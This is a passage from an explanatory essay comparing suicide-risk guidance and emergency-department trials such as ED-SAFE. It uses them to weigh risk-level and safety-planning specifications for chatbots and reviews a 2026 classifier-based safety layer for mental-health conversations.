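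The two countries' rules differ less than they appear to, partly because they cover different patients. NG225 covers people who have already harmed themselves, so staff know there is something to discuss. American screening often covers every patient. Once a patient discloses suicidal thoughts, the advice is similar. According to The Hospitalist's *Supporting Suicidal Patients After Discharge from the Emergency Department*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends that all patients with suicidal thoughts, whatever their score, receive a referral, crisis numbers, collaborative safety planning and advice on making the home safer.

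Guidance in both countries therefore recommends that clinicians ask directly, look beyond the score and plan for safety. The two countries differ on whether a risk level should help decide what happens next. iatroX's *Suicide-related self-harm assessment and safety planning*, an unofficial summary of American guidance, describes matching the next step in care to risk. NICE forbids this if it means withholding treatment from people rated low risk.

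A general-purpose chatbot has more in common with the American emergency department, since most of its users have never mentioned suicide. A hospital can ask every patient about suicide at the front desk, but users would not tolerate a chatbot that asked whenever someone wanted help with chemistry. The chatbot needs a reason to ask, which the wording of a message can provide.

### Whether asking does harm

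Many professionals believe that asking about suicide can make people more suicidal, as *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes. The review *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide studies might increase participants' risk. The review concludes that the data suggest otherwise, and that talking about suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. In one study it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder did not find the subject distressing. The sample was very small, and patients who dreaded the conversation may not have volunteered.

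The ED-SAFE study provides larger but less direct evidence. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,376 suicidal adults from eight American emergency departments, each followed for a year. During the study, the hospitals began to screen every patient for suicide risk. Among the participants, 22.9% attempted suicide under usual care and 21.5% after universal screening began, so there was no sign of harm. But the researchers phoned participants in every phase to ask about suicide, so the study had no comparison group that went unasked.

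This is enough to justify asking a direct question when there is a reason to, but it gives a developer no guidance on how to word it. In *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016) planned a review of that question because, they wrote, there was considerable evidence on what to assess but little on how to ask or reply. The studies of asking also relied on people to ask the questions, and people can soften a question with their tone of voice.

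### Screening, planning and phone calls

ED-SAFE is most useful for comparing screening alone with screening plus help. Each hospital went through three phases in the same order: usual care, universal screening, then screening with an intervention. In the last phase, doctors were supposed to do a second, standardised risk screening, and nurses were supposed to give patients a safety plan to fill in. Advisers, mostly psychologists, then made up to seven calls to the patient over a year and up to four to a relative or friend. The table shows the results alongside those of two later projects.

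| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-SAFE, 1,376 adults | Three phases in a fixed order | Suicide attempt within a year | Usual care 22.9%; screening 21.5%; screening and intervention 18.3% |
| Veterans' hospitals, 1,640 adults | Five emergency departments with safety planning and calls, four without | Suicidal behaviour within six months | Usual care 5.3%; planning and calls 3.0% |
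| ED-SAFE 2, eight emergency departments | Hospitals changed over at staggered times, in random order | Suicide or a suicide-related healthcare visit | Before 21%; during the change 22%; the year after 15.3% |

If the intervention in ED-SAFE caused the whole difference, it prevented an attempt by about one patient in 22. The total number of attempts fell by 28%, with a margin of error from no change to a 48% reduction. Changes over time could explain some of this because the researchers did not randomise patients, although adjusting for differences between the groups made little difference to the result. Five people died by suicide, three of them in the intervention phase, which is too few to show whether the intervention saves lives.

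The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department* reports that hospitals that only screened found more people at risk but did not reduce attempts. That is true of the patients in the study, but clinicians had already identified all of them as suicidal. The figures therefore would not show any benefit to people whom only screening would have found, such as the patient with the broken wrist.

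Staff also delivered the intervention inconsistently. They recorded the standardised second screening for only 17 patients, and 37% of those who took the first phone call said they had received a written safety plan. But 61% of all patients completed at least one call, and advisers left messages or sent letters to those they couldn't reach. The effect therefore probably came mostly from the follow-up contact. Miller and colleagues suggest that even the unanswered messages may have helped by showing concern.

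The veterans' study tested a package of safety planning and at least two follow-up calls. Patients offered the package also had twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment. The study compared hospitals that offered the package with hospitals that didn't, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomised trial. Other differences between the hospitals could account for part of the gap in outcomes, and only 60 patients showed any suicidal behaviour.

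ED-SAFE 2 has the best design of the three. It focused on getting ordinary hospital staff to do safety planning consistently, and the rates in the table improved only after the new routine was established. AHRQ, the American healthcare quality agency, reports the same rates. *Safety Planning for Youth* reports a 43% reduction, but the raw rates fell by 27%, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.

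In that review's pooled result for adults, safety planning reduced suicidal behaviour by 43% (margin of error 20% to 59%). *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* found no clear difference between people discharged from a site that used a prevention programme and matched people from other sites. After six months, the odds of a suicide attempt were 1.10 times as high in the programme group (0.89 to 1.35).

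None of these results isolates the effect of the plan itself. *A randomized, controlled trial of the safety planning intervention* describes a trial designed to do so, in which 484 emergency patients would receive either a safety plan or information about risk factors and warning signs. This protocol was published before the analysis was done. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review, found that planning seemed to work better with follow-up calls or coordinated care than alone.

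Follow-up is also the expensive part. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* reports that the original ED-SAFE programme was hard to sustain without research funding, although NIMH's *Emergency department intervention reduces adult suicide risk* reports that ordinary staff managed the simpler version in ED-SAFE 2. A chatbot could check in with a thousand users for almost nothing. It is unknown whether a message from software would help as much as a call from a psychologist, and a company would need the user's permission to send it.

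### Two specifications and one message

Suppose two developers write specifications for how a chatbot should respond to the student who wishes to go to sleep and not wake up "till it's over". Under the first, a risk-level specification, the chatbot assigns a level on the Columbia scale and sends the script for that level. Under the second, a safety-planning specification, the chatbot asks, listens, helps the user plan, and escalates if the user states a present danger.

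Under the risk-level specification, the message counts as a "yes" to question 1, so the chatbot shows a crisis line and suggests seeing a counsellor. Under the safety-planning specification, the chatbot says that the week sounds exhausting and asks whether the student just wants it to be over or has been thinking about suicide. The table covers the student's possible answers.

| What the student says next | Risk-level specification | Safety-planning specification |
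|---|---|---|
| They are only tired | The referral has already gone out | Accepts the answer, says they can come back to the subject, and returns to chemistry |
| They have thought about suicide but have no plan | Question 2 calls for the same referral as question 1, so the script repeats | Asks what has been happening and what has helped before, gives a crisis line, and starts a safety plan with someone the student could contact tonight |
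| They intend to act tonight | Moves to the highest level and sends the emergency script | Urges them to call emergency services and someone nearby, alerts a human reviewer, and keeps talking |

A developer could improve the risk-level specification by having the chatbot ask question 2 before it sends anything, as the screener requires. The two specifications would then produce almost the same behaviour with a tired student or one in immediate danger. They would still differ in the middle row, where the chatbot can either repeat a referral or help with the next few hours. The trials favour helping, though human staff gave the help in those trials.

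The safety-planning specification also has a weakness, because some people in danger won't say so. If the student writes "I'm fine, forget it" after an hour of saying goodbye to people, the chatbot shouldn't wait for a clearer statement. The developer could let strong evidence elsewhere in the conversation outweigh a denial, but the chatbot would then have to make some of the judgements that a rule about stated danger was meant to avoid.

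It is also much harder to audit. With the risk-level specification, an auditor can compare the chatbot's ratings with clinicians' and check by computer whether the right script appeared, so two auditors should get nearly the same answer. There is no such test for whether a chatbot listened well, or was right to return to chemistry. In DistressBench, even clinicians marking replies against the same written criteria agreed only moderately.

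Some parts do have yes-or-no answers. An auditor can check whether the chatbot asked about suicide in plain words, whether the plan names a real person, whether the chatbot escalated in its first reply after the user stated a danger, and whether it made the referral that SB 243 requires. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* similarly scores apps on whether they let users add personal contacts and offer specific support rather than just a list of hotlines. But if developers train a chatbot on such a checklist, it may learn to fill in all six headings of a plan with generic advice.

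### A multi-turn design from July 2026

One recent design tries to keep the checkable steps and the open conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built a safety layer that sits outside the chatbot and works in three stages:

1. A small classifier reads each new message together with the whole conversation so far and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
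2. A larger reasoning model, the "pass-gate", checks every flag against a written policy. It screens out figures of speech, academic discussion and past events with no sign of current danger.
3. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the layer adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt. These tell it to acknowledge what the user said, express concern, offer crisis resources if the danger is imminent, and carry on the conversation. If the message is ambiguous, the chatbot asks what the user means before it escalates.

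The instructions draw on NICE's guideline and the Columbia scale, but the layer assigns no low, medium or high rating. A company could log the label, the pass-gate's decision and the added instructions for every reply. An auditor could then see whether a bad reply came from a misreading or from a correct reading handled poorly, although clinicians would still have to judge the reply.

To test the layer, the researchers used a language model to play 200 invented patients based on accounts people posted on Reddit. Five psychologists rated 662 conversations without knowing which ones used the layer. With it, the estimated chance of a proportionate response to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Most of the improvement came from a drop in responses that were too weak. Excessive responses became only slightly more common,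 and the psychologists saw no clear loss of rapport.

The paired conversations were identical until the layer first confirmed a risk, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added instructions well. It probably reveals little about conversations in which the layer detected no risk. The layer detected 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the individual messages that at least one psychologist considered risky. A single late detection was enough for a conversation to count as detected, and on average the layer reacted about two turns after the first psychologist would have. Some of the missed messages were borderline, since the psychologists often disagreed about when a risk began.

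The layer also flagged 15% of the safe conversations. The published figures imply that all of these false alarms were for harm to others. The lack of false alarms for self-harm is encouraging, but 400 test conversations are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, most self-harm flags among ordinary users would be wrong. For violence, the chatbot's instructions are to clarify an unclear threat without asking for names, places or times. This keeps the conversation from becoming an interrogation, but a reviewer may then lack the details needed to judge a specific threat.

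Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, the company that sponsored the study, and the tenth has received an advisory payment from it. The results are psychologists' opinions of replies to simulated patients, so they can't show whether a real user would be safer. Areias and colleagues cite the Stanley–Brown safety plan as a source, but their published response principles don't include a step for writing one. The layer also doesn't track risk from one conversation to the next, so it can't provide the follow-up contact that probably produced most of the benefit in ED-SAFE.
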